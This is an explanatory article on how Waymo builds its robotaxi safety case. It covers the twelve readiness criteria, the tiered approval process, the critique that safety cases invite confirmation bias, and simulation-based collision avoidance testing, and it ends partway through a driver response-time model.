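# Crash Records in Waymo's Safety Case: What Field Data Can and Cannot Validate

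## Safety cases and the two directions of evidence

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that began as a Google self-driving car project in 2009, runs a driverless taxi service. In 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch. Whenever Waymo wants to introduce new software, a new car model or a new city, its managers must decide whether the combination of software, car and city is safe enough before it carries any paying riders. A safety case is the written argument that such a decision is sound.

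UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". It is usually organized as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top and narrower claims below that together would make the top claim true. Each branch ends in evidence, such as test results, and a reason why that evidence bears on the claim above it. Waymo's top claim is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides this claim by the source of the hazard: the car's architecture (a blind spot between sensors), its driving (passing too close to other road users), or the operation of the service (a malicious stranger getting into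 the car).

Safety cases come from industries in which one failure can kill many people. Favarò and colleagues trace them to inquiries after disasters, including Lord Cullen's into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, and Admiral Gehman's into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The British Ministry of Defence defined the idea more formally in its standards for military equipment.

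People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and the engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that they will tend to collect evidence that supports approval. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give it as one reason for publishing their approach. Publication only partly addresses the risk, because an outsider who knows the method still cannot see which evidence the writers left out.

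### What the car does, and where

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, including steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres. SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation in levels up to 5, and Waymo builds for Level 4. At that level the system does not rely on a person to take over. If a main computer fails, or the car meets conditions outside its approved limits, the system itself has to bring the car to a safe state. Waymo's remote staff can send it information or directions, but they do not drive the car.

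A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for: road types, speeds, weather, times of day and map areas. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that a software release has one ODD for all cities, but its conditions occur in different proportions in each. Rain of a certain intensity may be within the ODD everywhere but fall far more often in one city than in another, so the risk differs between them even though the software and its permitted conditions are the same.

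Waymo calls its driving "rider-only" when there is no human driver in the car, as opposed to testing with a trained specialist at the wheel. The term is slightly misleading because the car may have no rider either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state regulators' data that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger. These empty trips count as rider-only miles, and Waymo's published crash rates include crashes on them.

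### Absence of unreasonable risk

No car journey is free of risk, so anyone who calls a driving system safe needs a threshold. In automotive standards, the threshold is the absence of unreasonable risk. U.S. law similarly defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen (49 U.S.C. 30102).

Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards. ISO 26262 concerns harm from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448 extends the idea to a system that works exactly as its engineers built it and still is not good enough, such as an intact camera facing a low sun. Favarò and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, string the definitions together:

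- Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
- An acceptance criterion is a condition that represents the absence of unreasonable risk.
- A validation target is a value that lets the developer argue that the criterion holds.
- Residual risk is what remains once all the safety measures are in place, and it is this remainder that has to satisfy the criteria.

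Suppose, for example, that one acceptance criterion requires the car to have a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. Waymo publishes its crash data on its Safety Impact page, which puts the human rate at 0.21 per million miles. If such crashes happen at random at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of seeing none in m million miles is e^(−rm). With r at 0.21, that chance drops to 5% at about 14.3 million miles. A developer could set 14.3 million miles without a serious-injury crash as the validation target, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of reaching it.

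The word "unreasonable" is a weak point in this approach. ISO's definition leaves society to judge what is unreasonable, but nobody has agreed on a number for driverless cars. In practice, Waymo's Safety Board, a group of senior executives, approves the targets. Favarò and colleagues left those targets out of the 2025 paper. They argue that industry and regulators will have to settle minimum values together, after discussing more precisely what to measure.

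### Why fewer crashes may not be enough

A simpler alternative to this standard, which specialists call positive risk balance, is that the car should do less harm overall than human drivers would over the same miles. It appeals to the public because anyone can understand the comparison, and a crash count can settle it with enough miles. But it is a net figure, so harm avoided in one place can offset harm caused in another.

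An imaginary fleet drives 100 million miles and is in five serious-injury crashes. Human drivers, at 0.21 per million miles, would have been in 21, so the fleet's total is 76% lower and the balance is clearly positive. But in all five crashes, the car drove past the barriers of a closed construction zone and hit a road worker, and the developer knew about the fault after the first. Few people would call that risk reasonable, because engineers could have removed its cause and the same small group of workers bears all of it. A safety case built on absence of unreasonable risk can catch the problem, because it treats entry into closed work zones as a separate hazard with its own criterion, which has to be met regardless of the 16 crashes avoided elsewhere.

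California's Department of Motor Vehicles applied something like this reasoning in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered a restricted construction zone, and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The case doesn't perfectly match the imaginary fleet, because Waymo publishes no comparison of its freeway crashes with those of human drivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether its freeway driving had a positive balance. The ban does show that a regulator can find a risk unacceptable without waiting for a crash.

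Waymo treats the two standards as compatible. Its twelve approval criteria include comparisons with human drivers, along with criteria that have no human benchmark, such as cybersecurity.

### Evidence before and after deployment

Nobody can collect the 14.3 million driverless miles in the invented example until somebody has approved driving without a human at the wheel. By September 2020, shortly before it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a driver (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). At the rate Waymo now gives for human drivers in Phoenix, 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, an average person would have about an 87% chance of driving 74,000 miles without one. A record with no injury crashes over that distance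 would therefore have been very weak evidence of safety. Deaths are rarer still, so a test based on them would need far more miles. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that demonstrating safety only by driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions.

Approval of a release has to rest on prospective evidence, which developers gather before deployment to predict how the release will perform. Waymo gathers it from simulation, closed test tracks, public-road driving with a specialist in the car, and the records of earlier releases. This evidence is available in time to stop a bad release, but it is only as reliable as the simulations and assumptions behind the prediction. Retrospective evidence comes from what cars did after deployment, and its best-known form is the number of crashes per million miles. It doesn't rely on a simulator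 for outcomes, but it becomes available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

In 2023, Favarò and colleagues described the path to harm as a chain in which some condition triggers a hazardous behaviour, the behaviour exposes somebody to danger, nobody regains control in time, and harm follows. Measures near the start of the chain, such as how often a car follows too closely, are leading indicators, and measures at its end, such as collision counts, are lagging indicators. Leading indicators accumulate quickly, so they are useful to a small fleet, but only if they correlate with later harm. Lagging indicators do not depend on that correlation, but Favarò and colleagues expected it to take "a number of years" to gain high confidence in them.

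Leading indicators are often assessed prospectively and lagging indicators retrospectively, but either kind can be assessed either way. For example, engineers can estimate a lagging indicator prospectively by simulating a new release and predicting its collision rate. They can also measure a leading indicator retrospectively by counting close passes by cars already in service.

### What Waymo has published and what it claims

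Waymo has described its approach in public documents but has not published the safety case itself. In October 2020, Webb and colleagues described how the company tests its system and decides that it is ready. In March 2023, Favarò and colleagues explained how it builds a safety case around those methods, in what they called "a methods paper, not a results paper". In 2025, they set out the criteria for approving a release.

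The 2025 paper also explains most clearly how the two directions of evidence should fit together. It holds that estimates from simulation, closed-course and road testing qualify a system before deployment, and are then "eventually confirmed by retrospective measures" for a specific operational design domain. *Safe to Deploy*, a Waymo blog post about the paper, similarly says that data from after deployment "validate that our predictions manifest the desired outcomes in real life".

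On its Safety Impact page, Waymo says that crash data do not establish whether a release is "safe enough", a claim it makes before the release through its approval process and safety case. But it adds that good results build confidence in that process, and so in similar results when the company expands into new areas. This is a larger claim than the one in the 2025 paper, because it requires that whatever made the forecasts right in the old areas still holds in the new ones. Confirming a prediction for one ODD only requires comparing the forecast with the outcome there.

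The further the service expands beyond its record, the more the safety case depends on that belief. Waymo's published record covered 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, up from the little over 220 million that *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) reported for three months earlier. Nearly nine-tenths of the miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest from Austin and Atlanta. The service already operates in many more places. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public, and UA.News reported 15 markets by early December. Waymo also announced in July that it had begun testing its system on a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

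Freeways are another gap, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* that the company had been selling freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and suspended them in every market after the California ban. The crash figures also leave a gap for snow. Waymo notes that the cities they cover have no appreciable snowfall, but Denver, where service opened in September, does.

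## How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo uses the term "readiness determination" for the decision to deploy. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* lists the changes that require one: a software upgrade, a major hardware change, the move from supervised to driverless operation, and any significant expansion of the operational design domain. Each determination covers one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle model, for one use such as ride-hailing. It also depends on where the cars will run and how many miles they will drive, so approval for a small fleet in Phoenix would not automatically cover a large one in San Francisco.

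Suppose a new release lets the cars drive in denser fog. With the current software, they pull over when visibility drops below 150 metres. With the new release, they would keep driving until it drops below 60 metres. Favarò and colleagues (2025) mention denser fog as an example of a newer capability that calls for care, but this release and all the numbers in the example are invented.

### Three layers of hazards

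Engineers must first identify what could go wrong. Waymo sorts these hazards into the same three layers it uses to divide its top claim: architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. The architectural layer covers the base vehicle, the sensors, the computers and the interfaces between them. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives. The operational layer covers the rest of the service, including contact with riders, remote and roadside assistance, maintenance and depots.

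Fog creates hazards in the car's hardware, its driving behavior and the fleet's operations. Droplets scatter the laser pulses that lidar sensors use to measure distance, and water can collect on a camera lens. The software may drive the car too fast for how far its sensors can detect objects. If the fog thickens beyond the permitted limit, dozens of cars may stop at once, more than the roadside crews can reach quickly.

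Engineers can sometimes fix a hazard in a different layer from the one where it appears. Favarò and colleagues (2023) give examples of fixes in each layer: a system that cleans the sensors, a driving policy that limits speed when something blocks the view, and a checklist before departure. They acknowledge that the layers overlap but say the division helps Waymo organize work across its teams.

Engineers can calculate a speed limit for fog from the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at v metres per second, with a reaction delay of t seconds and braking of a metres per second squared, needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. Say the sensors can reliably detect a pedestrian at 60 metres, the delay is half a second, and a damp road allows braking of 4 metres per second squared. The car can then drive at up to 20 metres per second (45 mph), because it covers 10 metres before it brakes and 50 while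 braking. If a film of water cuts the detection range to 40 metres, the limit falls to 16 metres per second (36 mph). Engineers can turn these figures into a requirement and test whether the car meets it.

### Five dimensions of driving behaviour

A company can run thousands of tests and still miss a whole type of situation. To check coverage of behavioural hazards, the 2023 paper uses five dimensions:

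- Severity potential is how much harm could result. For injuries, Waymo draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).
- Conflict role separates the initiator, whose surprising action starts a conflict, from the responder, who has to react to it.
- Behavioural capability covers obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts, and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun.
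- Functionality status separates a system in normal working order from one with a fault or reduced performance.
- Level of aggregation separates criteria that can judge a single event from those that judge only a rate over many events.

Waymo maps each test method onto this space to see which parts it covers. Without severity, the other four dimensions give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover only one of them: a fully working car, in the responder role, avoiding collisions, with results judged in aggregate. Another method has to test for conflicts that the car starts, such as when it brakes hard in fog in front of a truck whose driver can barely see it.

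Some combinations are hard to judge even when Waymo has data for them. A failure of the driving software, for example, has no clear equivalent in human driving. A comparison with human drivers might make sense for a blown tyre, since they can have one too.

The dimensions help Waymo find gaps in its testing of known hazards, but they won't reveal a fog hazard that nobody has thought of. Favarò and colleagues call the search for such hazards "discovery", and one of the approval criteria tracks how often this search finds new high-injury scenarios.

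### The twelve criteria

Waymo reviews each release against twelve criteria. The last column below shows which kinds of evidence each one uses (simulation, track, road or process). "Process" means evidence that people completed an analysis or procedure properly. Favarò and colleagues sort the criteria by testing activity instead, so some entries in that column are inferences from their descriptions.

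| Criterion | What it measures | Target or comparison | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards in all three layers, by probability and worst plausible harm | A risk target for each cause; all planned analyses and resulting safety requirements completed and verified | Process |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Mitigation or escalation of every vulnerability with substantial risk | Process |
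| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements | A measurable test for each requirement; review of the risk from any not passed | Process, using simulation, track and road tests |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and their severity in conflicts that others start | A reference model of driver behaviour; minimum scores for groups of scenarios | Simulation and some track tests |
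| 5. Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | An adjusted human benchmark; comparison with earlier releases | Road and simulation |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Target rates that depend on the setting and scale | Road and simulation |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Minimum scenario scores; target rates per mile or per encounter | Road and simulation |
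| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on context, with a qualitative overall judgement | Road and simulation, drawn from all the criteria |
| 9. High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury | Minimum coverage and sufficient driving proficiency | Simulation and road, with qualitative review |
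| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome | A decision on every bug within scope | Process, using bugs found on the road and in simulation |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Approval of every issue above "very low" risk; deadlines for resolving it | Process, using road and simulation findings |
| 12. Field safety | New or previously unaccepted hazards in service | Action that matches the possible harm; a healthy monitoring programme | Process, using records from cars in service |

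The criteria give two kinds of assurance. Collision avoidance testing can show that the car performed badly in a set of scenarios. Other criteria are process-based, and Favarò and colleagues name system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples. A process criterion such as system safety can show that engineers finished their analyses and verified the fixes, but a completed analysis may still have missed something.

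Most rows of the table would apply to the fog release. The system safety team would look for ways water could blind the sensors, and the verification team would test the speed limit of 20 metres per second. Collision-avoidance tests would need to include pedestrians stepping out of the fog, and the high severity assessment would need to include multi-car pile-ups. If water on the lens remained a problem after the first fix, the risk managers might record it as an "escalated issue", with a deadline and a senior reviewer.

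In a hypothetical case with mixed results, the release meets most of its targets but misses the one for impeded progress because it stops too often as patches of fog come and go. Its predicted rate of injury crashes in dense fog is 0.8 per million miles, below a target of 1. But Waymo has few foggy miles on which to base that estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.

### Three tiers of approval

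The approval process begins before anyone has these results. Each method has an owner, who oversees its use and recommends targets for it. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, made up of senior technical and management staff, turns the owners' recommendations into guidance for the planned release. The Safety Board then approves the guidance, with or without changes. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to adjust a target to fit a disappointing result.

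After the tests, each owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the other tiers. The steering committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the final decision. Staff from the engineering, product, operations, safety and legal divisions take part.

Other reviews run alongside this one to check whether the service can support the new release and whether staff are ready to manage incidents. Waymo may add a review for a new vehicle model or set of sensors. Managers also see a "hillclimbing report", which compares frequently measured indicators between releases to check that a software change had the intended effect. New evaluation methods usually begin as background information of this sort, and some later become part of the formal review.

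The three tiers give specialists a way to reach the executives who decide, and Favarò and colleagues (2025) say that any senior leader can question the technical experts directly. But the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, so it could choose lenient targets at the start. Fixing the targets early only stops the Board from quietly lowering them at the end.

### What an approval fixes

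The Board can also limit how Waymo uses a release. Favarò and colleagues describe four settings that managers can adjust to control the remaining risk: the permitted conditions, the pace of the rollout, the maximum mileage of the fleet, and the share of that mileage driven in each city.

For the fog release, the Board could permit driving in visibility down to 100 metres and exclude denser fog until engineers have solved the stopping problem. It could start with a few cars in each city and add more on a planned schedule, with extra monitoring to see whether the cars behave as predicted. If they do not, a gradual release will have exposed fewer people to the fault than a full one.

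The last two settings limit how often the cars encounter the new conditions. Suppose the Board allows 10 million miles in the first month, divided equally between two cities. Dense fog covers 4% of miles in City A and 0.1% in City B, so the fleet would drive 205,000 foggy miles. If the Board instead allowed 2 million miles in City A and 8 million in City B, the foggy miles would fall to 88,000. At the pessimistic rate of 2 injury crashes per million foggy miles, the expected number of injury crashes in fog would fall from 0.41 to 0.18.

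A mileage cap does not make any single encounter safer, though. A cyclist who meets one of the cars in fog faces the same danger whether the fleet drives 88,000 miles in fog or 205,000. Favarò and colleagues treat the cap as a control on residual risk, which makes sense if risk means the total harm the fleet is likely to cause. But a cap alone cannot justify behaviour that is unreasonably dangerous to the person in front of the car.

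### Judgement instead of gates

The Board still has to decide whether a release with one missed target and one uncertain prediction is ready. Waymo has no formula for this. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from so many sources into a single number, so reviewers look at all the results together and judge them qualitatively.

Combining the criteria into a single score is questionable because they produce crash rates, completion percentages and written assessments, which have no common unit. The criteria also overlap. The assessment of vulnerable road users draws on events from all the other criteria, so a simple total could count one near miss with a cyclist several times.

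Waymo uses neither a formula nor formal gates, which are minimum results that every release has to achieve. According to the 2025 paper, none of the twelve criteria dominates the others, and a finding of unreasonable risk seldom depends on a single failing indicator. A single event can still block a release or restrict one already in service, and the paper reports that both have happened.

In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that failure to meet stated targets "will delay the approval process" and prompt immediate action. The two accounts are compatible if managers investigate a missed target and can then approve the release anyway. Neither paper reports how often managers have approved a release after a missed target.

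Pass/fail gates could reject safe releases by chance. Suppose there were twelve gates, and noisy data gave a safe release a 5% chance of failing each one. If the errors were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Managers would face pressure to loosen the gates. If they use judgement instead, they can ask whether a bad result reflects a real fault or a small sample.

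Other safety specialists put more weight on each requirement. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that an acceptably safe autonomous vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including lower overall risk than human driving, no transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, and no driving that would count as negligent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a process based on ISO 21448 that turns each acceptance criterion into one or more targets with clear pass and fail conditions.

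Their approach guards against a weakness in Waymo's. Most of the fleet's miles are in clear weather, so managers could accept a poor result in fog because the overall crash prediction is good. Likewise, a separate criterion for closed work zones would protect road workers only if a failure there blocked the release, and Waymo's published process leaves that decision to managers. A developer could use gates for a few severe hazards and judgement for everything else. This would avoid most of the false alarms and still block a release that fails on one of those hazards.

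### Where field data enters

Waymo's review uses records from cars already in service most directly in its fifth criterion, predicted collision risk. Waymo bases the prediction on real crashes and near misses from testing and past operations, combined with simulated ones. Data from an earlier release count only if that version remains "behaviorally relevant and in scope". For the fog release, a record of the old software yielding to pedestrians at a junction in clear weather may still be useful. But the old software pulled over in dense fog, so there are no field data on driving through it, which is the capability Waymo wants to add.

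Field data also help Waymo assess several other criteria. Waymo can use them to estimate how often its cars break traffic rules, and monitoring may reveal that engineers left out a requirement or wrote it badly. The review of software faults includes bugs found during road driving.

Waymo also uses crash rates to help set the scale on which engineers grade risks. It has calibrated the levels from "very low" upward to collision-rate benchmarks for the relevant context. Engineers can therefore compare a problem that has never caused a crash with the ordinary danger of driving. If a benchmark is too high for the local roads, every grade based on it will be too lenient.

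Under the twelfth criterion, field safety, Waymo looks for new hazards after deployment and can suspend all or part of the service in response. Before approval, reviewers check that the monitoring programme works. A release can therefore satisfy part of this criterion because Waymo is ready to detect problems, before anyone knows how common or serious they will be.

Favarò and colleagues place these uses of data in a "safety determination lifecycle" with three perspectives on safety. During development, safety emerges from sound engineering. At the readiness review, it is "an acceptable prediction and/or observation", supported by tests of the new release and field data from older ones. After deployment, it is "continuous confidence growth", as Waymo compares the cars' performance with the targets used to approve the release. The results inform later releases.

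Confidence in the cars' safety in a rare condition can grow very slowly. If a fleet has no injury crashes in m million miles, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/m per million miles, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. With no injury crashes in the first month's 88,000 foggy miles, Waymo could rule out only rates above 34 per million miles. Lowering that limit to 2 per million would require 1.5 million foggy miles without an injury crash, which would take 17 months at the same pace, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

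More miles per month would shorten the wait, but the Board capped mileage because it was unsure about the risk. Early restrictions protect the public but also slow the collection of data that could justify lifting them. In the first months, Waymo would learn more from studying individual near misses in fog than from the crash rate.

### Leveson's objection

So far this process has depended on the people inside it looking as hard for bad news as for good news. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, doubted that safety cases encourage this. She warned that people tend to collect evidence that supports approval, which is a form of confirmation bias. For example, someone who has to argue that a car can detect pedestrians in fog will naturally collect tests in which it detected them. A person in grey clothes standing beside a truck's bright headlights is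 more likely to occur to someone who has to explain how the car might hit a pedestrian.

The bias may spread to the people who check the work, because they start from an argument that someone else has arranged. The document could also replace the work. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that the accident report on a British Nimrod military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006 named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The report said they had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

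Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible risk, though they reject the premise that developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that when people treat a safety case as paperwork, they are likely to write it after the fact and then leave it unused.

### Waymo's reply

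Waymo responds directly to Leveson in the 2023 paper, saying that its safety case includes engineering practices from the development stage and so is not just a defence written afterwards. Waymo also uses STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed to find dangerous interactions between parts of a system. This analysis starts from what could go wrong, as she recommends.

The main reply is the Case Credibility Assessment, which Waymo designed before it began its formal safety case. It has three parts. The first examines the argument by checking whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim. The second examines the evidence, including how rigorously Waymo produced it and whether it covers the relevant situations. The third uses internal audits and feedback from operations to check that staff follow the written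 processes.

For each method, the safety case then makes two subclaims: that the acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the release meets it. In the fog example, Waymo would have to explain why 1 injury crash per million foggy miles is an acceptable target and why the prediction of 0.8 is credible.

Waymo sets out the supporting arguments in a table with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. It added the last two columns to guard against confirmation bias. Under limitations, for example, Waymo would have to state, to be honest, that the fog prediction comes from very few miles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly recommend that people writing a safety case search vigorously for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the case, and record how they resolved them.

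Waymo also separates the writers from the people whose work they assess. Certified safety experts lead the writing team, whose members did not develop or carry out the safety framework. The method owners check that the team has described their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

### How well the reply holds up

These measures should catch some weak arguments. An author who did not design the fog tests has less reason to defend them, and a limitations column is awkward to leave blank. But the template describes the counter-argument column as "Notes of the rejection of alternatives", so authors have to state an alternative and explain why Waymo rejected it. This helps them defend a choice of method but leaves no obvious place for an objection that turns out to be right. Authors might put an unresolved objection under limitations, where readers could mistake it for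 a minor caveat.

Although the authors are separate from the method owners, both groups and the additional reviewer work for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in expanding its service. They may be sincere and still share assumptions about which risks matter. Waymo (2025) reported that an outside firm has since audited the safety case programme, so the company no longer relies only on internal review of its procedures.

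Internal review has some value. In a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it does not badly affect the engineering representatives in civil aviation. The U.S. aviation regulator authorizes these engineers to approve technical data on its behalf, and some of them work for manufacturers. Ladkin's question is a fair challenge to the idea that employees cannot judge their own company's work. But those engineers check designs against the regulator's requirements, while Waymo sets most of its own targets.

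The unpublished targets are a bigger problem for outsiders. For one threshold in the high severity assessment, the 2025 paper prints only ">X%". The 2020 paper describes the specific scenarios and metrics in Waymo's collision-avoidance tests as proprietary. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a target was demanding, whether a release barely met it, or whether Waymo lowered it after an earlier failure.

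Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* says that safety cases can give regulators an "unprecedented line of sight" into how a company decides that its system is ready. They can do this if regulators see the completed case, including its targets, results and unresolved doubts. The public has only the template. Favarò and colleagues themselves warn that well-made arguments do not imply a good driving system.

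## Scenario tests in simulation and on the track

The fourth of Waymo's twelve criteria, collision avoidance testing, tests a release in thousands of emergencies caused by other road users. For example, a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the system has to brake or swerve at once. A test fleet may never encounter a particular conflict, so Waymo simulates them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the method and reports results for the release Waymo used to begin driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, so its numbers describe software from 2022.

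### Where the scenarios come from

Engineers start with a list of terms for the parts of a conflict: the types of road user, where each one starts and ends, the signs and signals, the road features and the manoeuvres. They combine these terms into candidate scenarios and discard the ones that cannot happen. For example, an oncoming car turning right cannot hit a Waymo that is also turning right. They also add conditions that could make a scenario harder, such as a steep hill, a low sun or a blocked view.

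The engineers then compare the list with crashes by human drivers. National databases cover the known types of crash, but police reports contain little detail about the seconds beforehand and leave out many minor collisions. Waymo therefore also uses dashcam footage and SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. SHRP2 recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, which give engineers realistic speeds and accelerations for the other road users.

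Waymo began with its scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, when it prepared tests for San Francisco and Phoenix. It dropped those involving roundabouts and faster roads, and added light-rail crossings. Its recorded driving contained too few conflicts to count, so it counted situations that might lead to them. Pedestrians were 8 to 9 times more common than in Chandler, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider veers out of a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

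Testing every variation would make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger, so Waymo picks representative ones. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, a parked van that hides the car matters far more than whether the road has two lanes or five. Waymo also avoids filling the set with conflicts that are trivially easy or impossible to survive. To check the difficulty, engineers run a simulated human driver through each group of scenarios at several reaction speeds. If slower reactions don't produce a significantly higher failure rate, they add scenarios to that group. The check doesn't use the release's results, so it cannot favour scenarios that the release passes.

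The finished set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists and the rest with vehicles. Waymo sorted them into 35 "safety groups" by type of conflict and type of road user. One group, for vehicles cutting across the car's path, includes left turns, right turns and straight crossings. *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, a separate paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, says that conflicts in a group should share the features that affect how avoidable and how severe they are.

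### Running the release

Most of the scenarios began on a closed track. Test drivers acted out a conflict at a safe distance while a Waymo car's sensors recorded it, and mannequins replaced people when the manoeuvre was too dangerous. Engineers could then move the other vehicle closer in the recording, or speed it up, until the Waymo car had to take emergency action. For conflicts they could not stage, such as those at high speed or with a light-rail train, they simulated the sensor data as well.

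The simulator runs the release's perception, prediction and planning software on the sensor data and calculates how the car would move in response. A real car's computers need time to process each step, so the simulator delays each software module by its 95th-percentile running time. The modules are unlikely to all be that slow at once, so the simulated car usually reacts a little later than a real one would.

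Results vary slightly between runs of the same software. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. In a group of 200, that would be up to three collisions, enough to change the result for a release that only just passed.

Waymo also reran the entire set in simulated light fog, which was within the operational design domain. It could test the invented fog release the same way before any car drove through denser fog. The result would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the effect of droplets on lidar and cameras.

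### Checking the simulator against a real car

Each time before it starts driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using a real car that runs the same software. A specialist sits at the wheel, but the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit something. The targets are soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, so a collision does little harm.

Waymo then makes two comparisons. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track, and in most scenarios the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real car at the same moment. If the real brakes took longer to respond than the simulated ones, the real car would pull ahead, and the second comparison could reveal the error. A steering error would be harder to find this way, because two cars can be level but half a metre apart sideways. Waymo tests the steering and braking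 hardware separately, on test benches and closed courses, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

Both comparisons are designed to show that the simulator is pessimistic. But a result that holds in "most" scenarios still allows the simulator to be too optimistic in a sizeable minority, and comparing total collisions could hide a crash that it failed to predict. The need for soft targets is a bigger limitation, because about half of the full set consists of conflicts with vehicles, and the track runs provide much less evidence about those.

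### The driver the car has to match

No driver can avoid every collision, so a count of simulated crashes means little without a comparison. Waymo compares the release with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is always attentive and never tired (Waymo, 2022). No real driver matches this model, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

The model first has to determine when this driver would react. Researchers used to assign fixed reaction times, such as 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal like a brake light. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that people react faster when a situation develops faster, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. A driver may see a car approaching on a side road long before it becomes a threat, but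 has no reason to brake while expecting it to give way.

Engström and colleagues start the clock at the first surprise, when something contradicts what the driver expected. In their account, evidence then builds up until the driver is convinced enough to act. To apply this to recorded conflicts, analysts mark the first surprising evidence and the point at which the danger should be clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. For rear-end conflicts, the model is:

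response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is clear immediately, and in 1.10 seconds if the danger takes a second to become clear.

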